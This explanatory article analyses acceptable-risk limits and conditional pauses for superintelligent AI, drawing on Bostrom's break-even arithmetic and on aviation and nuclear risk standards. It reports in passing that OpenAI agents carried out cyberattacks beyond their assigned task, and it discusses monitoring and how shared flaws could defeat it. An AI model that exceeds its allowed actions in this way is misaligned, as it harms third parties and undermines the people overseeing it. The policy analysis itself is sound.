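# Acceptable-risk thresholds and conditional pauses in the development of advanced AI

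## What is being decided, and the terms used

An acceptable-risk threshold, or risk limit, is the highest probability of a stated harm at which a decision-maker will still go ahead with an activity. Regulators have long set such limits for aircraft and nuclear plants. In the 2020s researchers, companies and governments began to ask whether there should be one for artificial intelligence far more capable than people, and at what level. A conditional pause is a halt in development that begins at a stated trigger, such as a dangerous ability in a new model, and lasts until the developer has met a stated condition.

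Acceptable-risk thresholds and conditional pauses both concern the decision whether to build and launch a system that could bring very large benefits but could also end in disaster. The decision-maker is perhaps a company's board, a government or several governments together. Not building has drawbacks too. The philosopher Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, much of which advanced AI might cure. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book Bostrom answers, think disaster almost certain and want a worldwide ban. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has a different worry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that not building the technology may simply leave it to authoritarian powers. The drawbacks of not building therefore depend on who is deciding, because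 this one arises only when some developers abstain and others carry on. If the whole world abstained, it would lose the cures, but nobody would fall behind a rival.

The question is pressing in December 2026 because the leading companies have taken it up. In September Amodei called for slower growth in what AI models can do, and Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, agreed, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. By then OpenAI had begun to halt some of its own training, which it did twice within three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. On 30 November OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people. The systems are already very strong. In September an unreleased OpenAI model proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, according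 to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In November AP reported an estimate by the research group METR that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with much of the speed-up probably due to help from AI.

### Superintelligence and catastrophe

Superintelligence usually means an AI system that far surpasses the best human minds in practically every kind of intellectual work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system about as capable as people across the full range of such work. Bostrom defines neither precisely, saying that the argument does not depend on exactly where the boundary falls. That is reasonable in a model, but a rule that must bind a company on a particular day needs a more precise definition. Bostrom also treats the launch as a single event, though he grants that in practice systems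 may improve and spread through the economy in small steps.

One route to superintelligence is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, with no human involvement in its full form. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in September that it does not yet know how to get all the way there safely.

"Catastrophe" covers harms of very different sizes. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses "systemic" for both this category and the European Union's "systemic risk". Extinction is the death of every human being. An existential catastrophe is the permanent loss of most of what humanity could have become. It could result from extinction, a collapse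 with no recovery, or AI systems taking control permanently.

These distinctions affect the calculations. Bostrom's simplest model measures outcomes in years of life and defines failure as the immediate death of everyone. A world in which AI systems held permanent power over a healthy, long-lived human population would look like a success in that model, though many people would call it an existential catastrophe.

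The catastrophe probability of a system is the chance that launching it causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. Experts' estimates of it differ enormously. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) objects to picturing AI as a roll of cosmic dice, since the danger depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He is right, so a catastrophe probability applies to a particular system, launched in a particular way at a particular time. A limit is still needed, because some risk remains after the careful choices and someone has to judge whether it is small enough. Amodei believes that the right choices can make it very small. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz replies that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

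### What a limit has to name

A government could not apply a rule that accepts "a 10% risk from AI" without specifying the harm and what period or activity the 10% covers. A 10% risk of a costly cyberattack might be tolerable for a very useful product, but most people would want to know much more before accepting a 10% risk of extinction. Even when the harm is extinction, a 10% limit can describe very different policies, depending on whether it applies to each year or to each launch. The table treats the risk from each year, and from each launch, as independent.

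| How the limit reads | Risk it allows over ten years | Risk it allows over a century |
|---|---|---|
| 10% per launch, with a single launch | 10% | 10% |
| 10% per launch, with one launch a year | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 10% per year | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 10% per century | about 1% | 10% |

Treating the risks as independent is a simplification. If the first superintelligence turned out well, it might protect people against later ones, and if several companies' systems shared a flaw, they would fail together. But the spread in the table is too wide for any such correction to close. This is why other industries write the unit into the rule, with limits per flight-hour in aviation and per plant-year in nuclear power.

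Whoever sets a limit must also specify which decision it governs and what the risk is compared with. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) list starting a large training run and releasing a model as typical decisions. Their sample rule is that the likelihood of criminals using an AI system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. This rule caps only the risk that one system adds, so ten companies could each follow it while the total risk rose well above what anyone had meant to allow.

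Public commitments often leave these blanks unfilled. OpenAI said in its November proposal that it would rather give up superintelligence than build it in a way that takes away people's control over what happens to them, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The harm is clear enough, loss of control rather than death, but the statement gives no probability. A strict reading sets the limit at zero, which no developer could ever show it had met. Under a looser reading, the acceptable chance of losing control is unspecified.

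### Launch risk and background risk

Launching superintelligence carries a one-time risk. Background risk is the yearly chance of death or disaster from other causes until superintelligence is built, and it accumulates. Some writers call the first "transition risk" and the second "state risk". Bostrom compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease. An operation carries a high immediate risk of death. Without it, the risk of a fatal heart attack is small on any one day but accumulates over time. Bostrom prefers this comparison to the more common one with Russian roulette, where a person who refuses to play is safe.

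If the background risk of extinction is *b* per year, the chance of surviving *T* years is (1 − *b*)ᵀ. At an illustrative risk of 0.1% a year, waiting ten years carries about a 1% chance of extinction. Waiting a hundred years carries about a 9.5% chance, nearly as much as a single launch with a 10% probability of catastrophe.

The size of the background risk depends on whose interests count, so two people who agree on every fact about AI can still disagree about how much harm a year of delay would do. On a person-affecting view, only the interests of people who already exist count, so every ordinary death during the wait is a loss that a successful launch might have prevented. Bostrom's 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. On an impersonal view, the lives of people who may exist in future also count. Ordinary deaths then matter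 much less to the decision, because new generations follow, and the most important background risk is a disaster that ends or cripples humanity.

In Bostrom's simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. The timing models built on it turn this into a constant death rate of one in forty, or 2.5%, a year. At that rate, about 22% of today's population would die within ten years, while the actual number of deaths suggests 7 or 8%. Most people die late in life, and a constant rate moves many of those deaths earlier, so it overstates the harm of short delays.

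Background risk may also change over time. Bostrom thinks systems just short of AGI could raise it, for instance by spreading the ability to make biological weapons, while medical progress would take longer to lower it.

The formal models use thresholds that come from comparing the two kinds of risk. The break-even risk is the catastrophe probability at which launching now and never launching have equal expected value (the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). But launching later is usually also an option. If waiting makes the system safer, the more useful threshold is the stopping risk, the catastrophe probability at which the harm from waiting longer equals the benefit. It is normally lower than the break-even risk, because launching now may be better than never launching but worse than launching two years later.

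### Risk limits, capability thresholds and compute thresholds

A risk limit is set directly on the likelihood and severity of harm, which are what people care about. But nobody can yet estimate these reliably for advanced AI, so companies and regulators use proxies that are easier to measure.

A capability threshold is a level of ability in a model that triggers extra safeguards or a halt. One example is the ability to give a novice working instructions for a biological weapon. Koessler and colleagues regard capability as an imperfect proxy for risk, because the harm also depends on how many malicious people have access to the model, how competent they are, and how well society has prepared. A model that is fairly safe one year could therefore be dangerous in another.

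Capability thresholds usually come with an if-then commitment, a promise that if a model has capability X, the developer will have safeguards Y in place or delay until it does. For example, under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At a "Critical" threshold, it must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

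A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a model receives closer scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to notify the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Training computation is easy to count, and developers can estimate it before training begins. But it is a cruder guide to danger than a model's capabilities, and Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter.

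Recent evidence suggests that training compute thresholds have become less effective even as a filter. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Those models fall below the American threshold. METR, in the analysis that AP reported, also ruled out growth in training computation as the reason for Anthropic's faster progress.

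The vocabulary is unsettled and can mislead. In 2023 OpenAI called its capability thresholds "risk thresholds", although it had defined them without specifying any likelihood or severity of harm. At the Seoul summit on AI in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and they could define these by capabilities, estimates of risk or other means. A company can therefore have well-developed thresholds without ever having stated what chance of disaster it accepts. Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that the companies did not appear to have clear limits of that kind. They recommend that companies state one and use it to decide where to set their capability thresholds.

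### The parts of a pause

A pause has four parts: which activities stop, what starts the pause (the trigger), what the developer must show before it ends (the release condition), and who enforces it. People who agree on "a pause" without specifying all four can mean incompatible things.

OpenAI's pause of August 2026 had all four, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes it. For two weeks the company stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it meant to deploy. The first trigger was an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task. The second was early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. During the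 halt OpenAI strengthened its research environments, tested them by attacking them, and expanded its monitoring. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it used smaller runs to gather "more evidence of alignment", meaning evidence that the model acts as its developers intend. OpenAI enforced the pause itself. The release condition for the large run looks like the weak part, because "more evidence" doesn't specify an amount, and OpenAI, which wants to resume, also decides when it has enough.

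Anthropic's delay of November 2026 fits the scheme less well. The company put off pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its latest model from November to January, according to the Associated Press story that WSOC-TV carried. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay, and that the company would extend it if it was not satisfied with its safety progress by January. A conditional pause in the full sense begins only when a stated trigger is met. This delay had no trigger, so it is a planned delay with a conditional end.

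The effect of a pause depends on what it stops. A pause on public release keeps a model away from outside users, including criminals, but the developer's staff can keep using it, even to help build its successor. It also does nothing about agents that misbehave during testing. A pause on internal use addresses both problems. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reach the internet, then let individual workloads resume after checking them. A pause on training prevents the creation of a more capable model but leaves existing models in use, so any harm they do continues. Bostrom's models place the pause after AGI exists but before its full deployment, which is very different from stopping the training that would produce it.

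An unconditional pause starts at once, whatever current models can do, and may last for a fixed time or indefinitely. Pacing means slower progress without a general halt. The labels do not always match the proposals. Amodei wrote on 30 November that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", but in the same essay he called for "blocking the training or deployment of models" that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. That is a conditional pause, presumably enforced by law. Mowshowitz reads Amodei as objecting to a pause that would hold back American companies but not China, and asks him whether a pause that bound everyone would be desirable.

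## Risk limits in other industries and what they imply for AI

People who want a limit for AI often begin with the numbers that regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants already use, and AI compares badly with them. *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025) reports that Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, has put the chance of AI causing catastrophic harm to humanity at 10%, and Amodei at 25%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that almost nobody would tolerate a one-in-ten risk from a plane, a drug or a reactor. How far the industrial limits should bind AI developers depends partly on how regulators set them, and that process was less scientific than the numbers make it seem.

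### One in a billion per flight hour

In the United States, a failure of an aircraft's systems is "catastrophic" if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Such a failure has to be "extremely improbable", which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) defines in *System Design and Analysis* (2024) as a probability of roughly one in a billion or less per flight hour. The limit applies separately to each way of failing. Less severe failures may happen more often. The limit is about one in 10 million per flight hour for those that could kill or seriously injure a small number of passengers.

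The limit of one in a billion per flight hour goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British officials took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that a tenth of these came from the design of the aircraft's systems. They therefore allowed at most one per 10 million flight hours from all such causes together. Checking that total for a whole aircraft proved impractical, so they assumed that the systems could fail catastrophically in at most a hundred ways and gave each an equal share, one per billion flight hours. The FAA has kept the figure because aircraft designed under it have been acceptably safe in service, but it warns against treating the figure as a goal for accident rates.

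Nobody can observe a rate that low before an aircraft enters service, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flying. Engineers instead calculate it from the failure rates of parts. If two independent parts each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Multiplying the rates this way is valid only if one failure does not make the other more likely, so the FAA expects engineers to check for common causes. With narrow exceptions, it also rejects any design in which a single failure could be catastrophic, whatever the calculated probability. If experience shows that a failure can happen, the FAA will not approve the design just because the failure's calculated probability is below one in a billion.

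### Nuclear limits and "as low as reasonably practicable"

British nuclear limits apply to a person's risk of death rather than the risk of a machine failing. Koessler and colleagues report that, for a member of the public, a risk above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is "unacceptable" and a risk below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, uses the same figures for industrial hazards generally in its 2001 policy statement, *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. For workers, the upper limit is 1 in 1,000.

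HSE justifies the lower line by comparing it with ordinary mortality. A person's risk of dying from any cause averages about 1 in 100 a year over a lifetime, so an extra 1 in a million is barely noticeable. The upper line is less well justified. HSE based it on the activities that are hardest to control and on international agreements, and it concedes that the line is rarely decisive, because hazards that bad usually provoke public concern anyway. Most British industries keep risks well below the upper line. In the late 1990s, for example, the public's risk of death from gas was about 1 in 1.5 million a year.

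Between the two lines, an operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. This means taking every further precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn document for inspectors of major chemical sites, values preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008 prices. It also mentions a suggestion that operators near the upper line should spend up to ten times the benefit. On that basis, such an operator would have to adopt a measure expected to save one life unless it cost more than about £16.5 million. The multiplier falls towards one as the risk decreases.

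An AI developer under this duty could not stop working on safety once its estimated risk fell below the limit. If another three months of testing would make a model noticeably safer at a proportionate cost, the developer would have to do the testing. Most capability thresholds, by contrast, allow the developer to go ahead once it has put specified safeguards in place.

### Accidents that kill many people at once

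A chemical plant beside a housing estate may pose only a small risk to each resident and still be able to kill hundreds of them in one accident. Limits on individual risk don't account for this, so regulators also set limits on large accidents. They usually use a curve that plots the number of deaths, N, against the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. The tolerable frequency falls as N rises.

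HSE fixes one point on such a curve. It regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency at a single major industrial site exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from Canvey Island on the Thames, where people lived near a cluster of industrial installations. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and after improvements ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable.

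To get from one point to a line, HSE's guidance for chemical sites assumes that the tolerable frequency falls in inverse proportion to the number of deaths:

F(N) = (1/5,000) × (50/N) = 0.01/N per year

The annual limit is 1 in 50,000 for 500 deaths and 1 in 500,000 for 5,000 deaths. For 8 billion deaths, roughly everyone alive, it is 1 in 800 billion, or about 1 in 10¹².

There are good reasons to distrust this answer. HSE says that its criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. Extending it to extinction multiplies the number of deaths by 160 million. The answer also depends heavily on the slope of the line. If the tolerable frequency fell with the square of the number of deaths, which would express a special aversion to large disasters, the limit would be about 1 in 10²⁰. HSE has also treated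 the line less strictly than the word "intolerable" implies. Its guidance told inspectors that current policy was not to enforce reductions where only the risk of multiple deaths was too high. Finally, nobody could ever show that a technology met the limit, because the chance that a safety analysis is wrong is never below 1 in 800 billion.

HSE's limit on individual risk is much looser when applied to extinction. Extinction would kill everyone, so an extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 a year would put each person at HSE's upper limit. That risk is 80 million times higher than the extrapolated limit allows, although both limits come from the same document. It is surely too high, since it would mean an average of 800,000 deaths a year, and HSE says that a low risk to each person can still add up to an unacceptable total. It is still useful as a ceiling, and a 10% risk of extinction in a single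 year would be a thousand times higher.

The HSE criterion is more useful for smaller disasters. California's threshold for a catastrophic AI risk, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, is almost the same as the accident size that criterion covers. A regulator considering AI-assisted attacks on that scale could start from HSE's figure of 1 in 5,000 a year without extrapolating to a different size, though the kind of hazard would still be very different.

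### Atmospheric ignition

The closest precedent for a calculation about extinction comes from the atomic bomb. In 1942, physicists on what became the Manhattan Project asked whether a nuclear explosion could heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse, and whether the fusion could then spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others compared the rate at which the reactions would release energy with the rate at which the hot air would lose it. They found that the air would lose energy faster, so the reaction would die out. The margin narrowed at extreme temperatures, but the planned bombs could not reach those temperatures.

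The popular story that the Trinity test of 1945 went ahead while the scientists were still unsure whether it would kill everyone is mostly false. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment*, a reply to the use of this story in the AI debate, calls it entirely false and points out that Edward Teller, who had raised the worry that a bomb might set the atmosphere on fire, was an author of the findings published in 1946. Bethe said in 1991 that this idea never occurred to him at the test, according to Horgan in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. The published findings were slightly more cautious, and called further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

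The calculation produced a ratio of energies, not a probability. The famous probability comes from a magazine feature that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959, fourteen years after the test. She based it on an interview with Arthur Compton, who had led the project's Metallurgical Laboratory. In Nautilus's reading, Buck said Compton would let the project proceed only if the chance of disaster was below three in a million, and the scientists' estimate allegedly met this limit. Other accounts, including Horgan's *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, give the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. According to Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, the radiation physicist Horace Dudley revived the three-in-a-million version in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1975. Bethe replied that there had been "no chance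 whatever".

The evidence that anyone set a numerical limit on the risk of extinction before Trinity is one journalist's report of Compton's recollection, and a leading physicist on the project contradicted the accompanying estimate. Compton may have had such a figure in mind, but the report is a poor basis for saying that the Manhattan Project accepted a three-in-a-million risk of ending the world.

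Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT, has nonetheless made Compton's A-bomb safety calculations a model for AI. He and three students proposed that developers calculate the "Compton constant", the probability that an advanced AI will escape human control, before releasing it, according to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*. Tegmark puts the chance that advanced AI will pose an existential threat at 90%, dev.ua reports.

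Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* draws almost the opposite lesson from the same episode. It argues that the severity of an outcome is little evidence of its probability, and that people who warn of AI catastrophe, including Amodei, owe the public strong evidence. The first point is correct, but severity does affect how much proof of safety to demand, which is why the FAA's limits tighten as the consequences get worse. In the 1940s, the people building the bomb did the calculation themselves before the test, which supports Tegmark's view of who should do the work. It is less clear that anyone can do such a calculation for AI. The physicists knew from theory which quantities to compare, and there is no equivalent theory of when an AI system will escape control.

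### Russell's figures

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, has proposed the best-known numerical limit. In December 2025, he said in pre-trial testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman that the extinction risk humanity would accept as reasonable "would be closer to 1 in 100 million per year". His benchmark was the background risk from asteroids and similar hazards, according to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*.

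Elsewhere Russell has derived a limit for extinction risk from the risk accepted for nuclear power. *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* quotes him as saying that if a 1 in 10 million chance of a meltdown per year is acceptable, the limit for extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. Koch, in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, gives the meltdown figure as 1 in a million and the extinction figure as 1 in 100 million. Because the meltdown figures differ by a factor of ten, the asteroid comparison is probably the more reliable basis for a limit.

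| Source of the limit | Harm | Highest accepted frequency |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | One kind of catastrophic system failure | 1 in a billion per flight hour |
| UK, individual risk | Death of a given member of the public | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| UK, large accidents | 50 or more deaths from one site | 1 in 5,000 a year |
| The UK large-accident limit, extended | 8 billion deaths | 1 in 800 billion a year |
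| Russell | Human extinction | 1 in 100 million a year |

Russell's limit is very strict by the standards of the AI debate, but it is 8,000 times looser than the extension of HSE's criterion. Russell also gives different figures for how far AI exceeds his limit, with 100,000 to a million times in one account and 10 million times in Koch's. The difference seems to come from whether the risk is measured in total or per year. A total risk of 10% is 10 million times 1 in 100 million, but spread over a century it is about 0.1% a year, which is 100,000 to a million times Russell's limits. The larger ratio is more appropriate for a single launch, because a 10% chance of extinction would use up ten million years of Russell's allowance at once.

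The asteroid benchmark is open to challenge because people already live with much larger dangers of their own making. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites a mean forecast of 5% for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 on the prediction platform Metaculus, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points. The other 2 points amount to a risk of about 1 in 3,700 a year, some 27,000 times the asteroid benchmark. A defender of faster development could argue that the risk from AI need only be below this higher figure, especially if AI would help to prevent pandemics and wars. But nobody judged those existing dangers acceptable, and they are a poor reason for adding another of similar size. They count in favour of a launch only to the extent that the launch would reduce them.

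OpenAI asked the court to exclude Russell's testimony, calling his views "speculative" and "alarmist", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*. That is a fair complaint about many estimates of AI risk, and Russell agrees that a reliable percentage is very hard to give, partly because nobody understands how these systems work. But the complaint doesn't apply to the 1 in 100 million figure, which is a limit on risk rather than an estimate of it. Uncertainty about the true risk makes it harder for a developer to show that it has met the limit, but doesn't show that the limit is wrong.

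### How well the limits transfer

Industrial risk limits usually assume that refusing a project does little harm. If the FAA turns down a new aircraft, passengers can fly on the old ones. HSE advises against most new housing near a hazardous chemical plant if residents would face a risk above 1 in 100,000 a year. That is ten times stricter than its general upper limit, partly because not building costs little compared with altering what already exists. Refusing superintelligence could do great harm, as in Bostrom's comparison with heart surgery. But a developer that is refused permission to launch a system this year can usually launch a safer one later, and people can keep using weaker AI in the meantime. The risk of launching should therefore be compared with the harm from that delay rather than from permanent refusal, unless further waiting would bring no more safety.

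Aviation and nuclear limits also depend on repeated experience. Thousands of aircraft fly every day, so regulators can see whether their assumptions hold, and engineers have failure rates for the parts, whereas the first launch of a superintelligence would happen only once. "Safe" is also harder to define for AI than for an aircraft, as Russell told Handelsblatt (*Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden*, 2026). *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that most AI risk standards date from before general-purpose systems and that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus. HSE normally expects operators to follow established good practice whatever their risk estimates show, but the most advanced AI does not yet have much established practice to follow.

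Some of the engineering rules carry over to AI better than the numerical risk limits. The FAA's ban on single points of failure, for example, can be applied without estimating a tiny probability. For AI, it would mean that no single flaw, such as a model having goals its developers did not intend, could lead to catastrophe unless several other protections also failed. The FAA's concern with common causes of failure also applies. If a developer uses copies of the same model to do dangerous work and to monitor that work, one flaw could cause both to fail.

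The largest difference between extinction risk and the risks other industries limit is that nobody could learn from an extinction. The FAA still uses the Concorde figure because decades of flying have supported it, and HSE expects to revise its decisions as knowledge improves. A limit on extinction risk would have to be right before the first failure. That is a reason to set a stricter limit than in aviation, where a badly chosen limit can kill hundreds of people but regulators can then improve it. The reason is weaker for smaller AI disasters, which regulators could study as they study plane crashes.

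The case for holding AI to industrial standards rests mainly on consistency and the burden of proof. A company that wants to operate a reactor has to show that it is safe. British law has also banned some substances because nobody could find reliable controls for them. The manufacture and use of one of these, the potent carcinogen 2-naphthylamine, have been illegal since 1967. Stuart Russell wants governments to apply the same discipline to AI by setting acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence, according to NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World*.

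HSE's own reasoning gives some support to the argument that AI's benefits make it different in kind from other industries. HSE observes that electricity kills people every year but saves many more, for example by powering lights and life-support machines. If superintelligence cut the ordinary 1-in-100 yearly risk of death by only a tenth, each person's risk would fall by 1 in 1,000 a year, which is ten times HSE's upper limit. HSE also allows risks above that limit for exceptional reasons, and accepts that people may tolerate different risks in war than in peace.

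This argument could justify a looser limit than Russell's, but it is a much weaker defence of a 10% risk. HSE's upper limit is meant to apply regardless of the benefits, so that individuals don't bear too much risk for the good of others, and a launch with a 10% risk would exceed it a thousandfold. The benefits of AI are also forecasts, whereas the lives saved by electricity are documented. A developer who relies on these forecast benefits has to show that they are likely, that they outweigh the risk, and that a later, safer launch would not deliver most of them anyway.

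## The break-even risk for people alive today

Bostrom argues in a 2026 paper that the benefits of superintelligence could outweigh even a very large risk of extinction. He adopts the person-affecting view for this argument and measures people's potential gains and losses mainly in years of life.

### From heart surgery to 97%

Everyone now alive will die, most of them within a few decades, unless medicine improves radically. In response to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Bostrom says one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". His argument assumes that a superintelligence that worked as intended might find cures for all diseases and therapies that reverse ageing, for instance by regrowing the neurons that an Alzheimer's patient has lost. If so, people who refuse to launch it are also choosing a path that ends in their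 deaths.

This is the reasoning behind Bostrom's comparison with heart surgery rather than Russian roulette. It is sound but incomplete, because his patient is much worse off than most people. Without the operation the patient has several months to live, while the average person in the model has 40 years and would demand a far safer operation or wait for a better surgeon. A failed operation also kills only the patient, not the rest of humanity.

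The 40 years are roughly the gap between global life expectancy at birth, about 73, and the median age, a little over 30. Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would raise remaining life expectancy to 1,400 years. Let *x* be the probability that a launch immediately kills everyone. Launching then gives an expected (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, because failure gives none, and never launching gives 40. Launching raises life expectancy if

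(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

Dividing both sides by 1,400 gives 1 − *x* > 0.029, so *x* must be below 0.971. The break-even risk is about 97%.

The general formula also allows for the quality of life:

*x* < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence and m₁ the rate after a successful launch. The weights q₀ and q₁ measure the quality of a year of life before and after. A constant death rate of *m* gives a life expectancy of 1/*m*, so life expectancies of 40 and 1,400 years correspond to m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400. Life expectancy adjusted for quality is q/m, and launching is better if (1 − *x*) × q₁/m₁ exceeds q₀/m₀. Rearranging this inequality gives the formula. If life is equally good before and after, the break-even risk is again 97%. If life after success is twice as good, it rises to 98.6%.

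Age makes little difference when the gain in lifespan is this large. The break-even risk is 99.4% for someone with 8 years left and 94.6% for a child with 75. Age matters much more if the medicine adds fewer years. If it gave everyone 20 extra years, the break-even risk would be 71% for the older person (1 − 8/28) and 21% for the child (1 − 75/95).

### How the inputs change the answer

The 97% figure depends heavily on the assumption that success would raise average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400. If it rose only to 60 years, perhaps because ageing proved too hard to treat, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

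Discounting has a similar effect. Some people value a year of life less simply because it comes later, and Bostrom uses 3% a year as a middle value for this preference. At a discount rate of ρ, a life with a constant death rate of *m* is worth 1/(*m* + ρ) years. Life without superintelligence is then worth 1/(0.025 + 0.03), or 18.2 years, and life after success is worth 1/(0.0007 + 0.03), or 32.6 years. The break-even risk is 1 − 18.2/32.6, or 44%. Even immortality would raise the break-even risk only to 45%, because later centuries are discounted so heavily. The correction doesn't apply to people who value a year of life at age 300 as much as next year.

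Bostrom also allows for the possibility that extra years lose value as life gets longer. In the formula he uses, a life of *y* years has a value proportional to *y* raised to the power 1 − γ, where γ measures risk aversion. At γ = 0 every year counts equally. The break-even risk becomes

1 − (40/1,400)^(1 − γ)

Bostrom's middle value for γ, drawn from studies in health economics, is 0.26. The ratio 40/1,400 is 1/35, and 1/35 to the power 1 − γ, or 0.74, is 0.07, so the break-even risk is 93%. His low and high values for γ, 0.15 and 0.35, give break-even risks of 95% and 90%. At γ = 0.9, the power is only 0.1, so the result is 0.70 and the break-even risk falls to 30%.

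A smaller gamble helps show which value of γ is realistic. Bostrom remarks that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. Someone with a γ of 0.26 would also refuse it, but would accept a 39% chance of immediate death for a 61% chance of living 80 more years instead of 40.

Few people would probably take that offer. At γ = 0.9, the highest risk they would accept is about 7%, which is closer to ordinary caution. So 0.9 may be the better value for gambles with one's whole life, though nobody knows whether a curve that fits ordinary lifespans also fits one of 1,400 years. The curve is unusable at γ = 1, where it makes immediate death infinitely bad and no risk acceptable.

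These corrections can also apply together:

| Assumptions | Calculation | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
| 40 years against 1,400 | 1 − 40/1,400 | 97% |
| 40 years against 60 | 1 − 40/60 | 33% |
| 3% discounting | 1 − 18.2/32.6 | 44% |
| Risk aversion of 0.26 | 1 − (1/35)^0.74 | 93% |
| Risk aversion of 0.9 | 1 − (1/35)^0.1 | 30% |
| 3% discounting, life twice as good after success, risk aversion of 0.26 | 1 − (18.2/65.1)^0.74 | 61% |
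| 3% discounting, risk aversion of 0.9 | 1 − (18.2/32.6)^0.1 | 6% |

The 61% comes from the settings Bostrom uses for many of his later calculations. Even the 6% is 600 times HSE's upper limit on annual risk to a member of the public. None of these figures accounts for the option of launching later.

### Whether success would bring 1,400-year lives

The figure of 1,400 years is calculated from death rates and is not a forecast of what medicine can do. In rich countries, about 0.05 to 0.08% of healthy people aged 20 to 25 die each year. If a person's annual risk of death stayed at 0.07% for life, their life expectancy would be 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. About 7% of people would die in the first century, and half would be dead after about 970 years. Bostrom calls the figure conservative because superintelligence could also reduce deaths from accidents and infections. That is reasonable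 if superintelligence stops ageing, but the formula also assumes that this happens after every launch that doesn't kill everyone.

Suppose instead that a launch that spares humanity has a one-in-ten chance of bringing 1,400-year lives, and otherwise leaves lifespans as they are. Average life expectancy among the survivors is then 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40, or 176 years, and the break-even risk is still 77%. Without discounting, then, the argument holds even if there is considerable doubt that the medicine will work. With 3% discounting it does not, because the break-even risk drops from 44% to 7%. The arithmetic is the same if the treatments certainly work but reach only a tenth of people.

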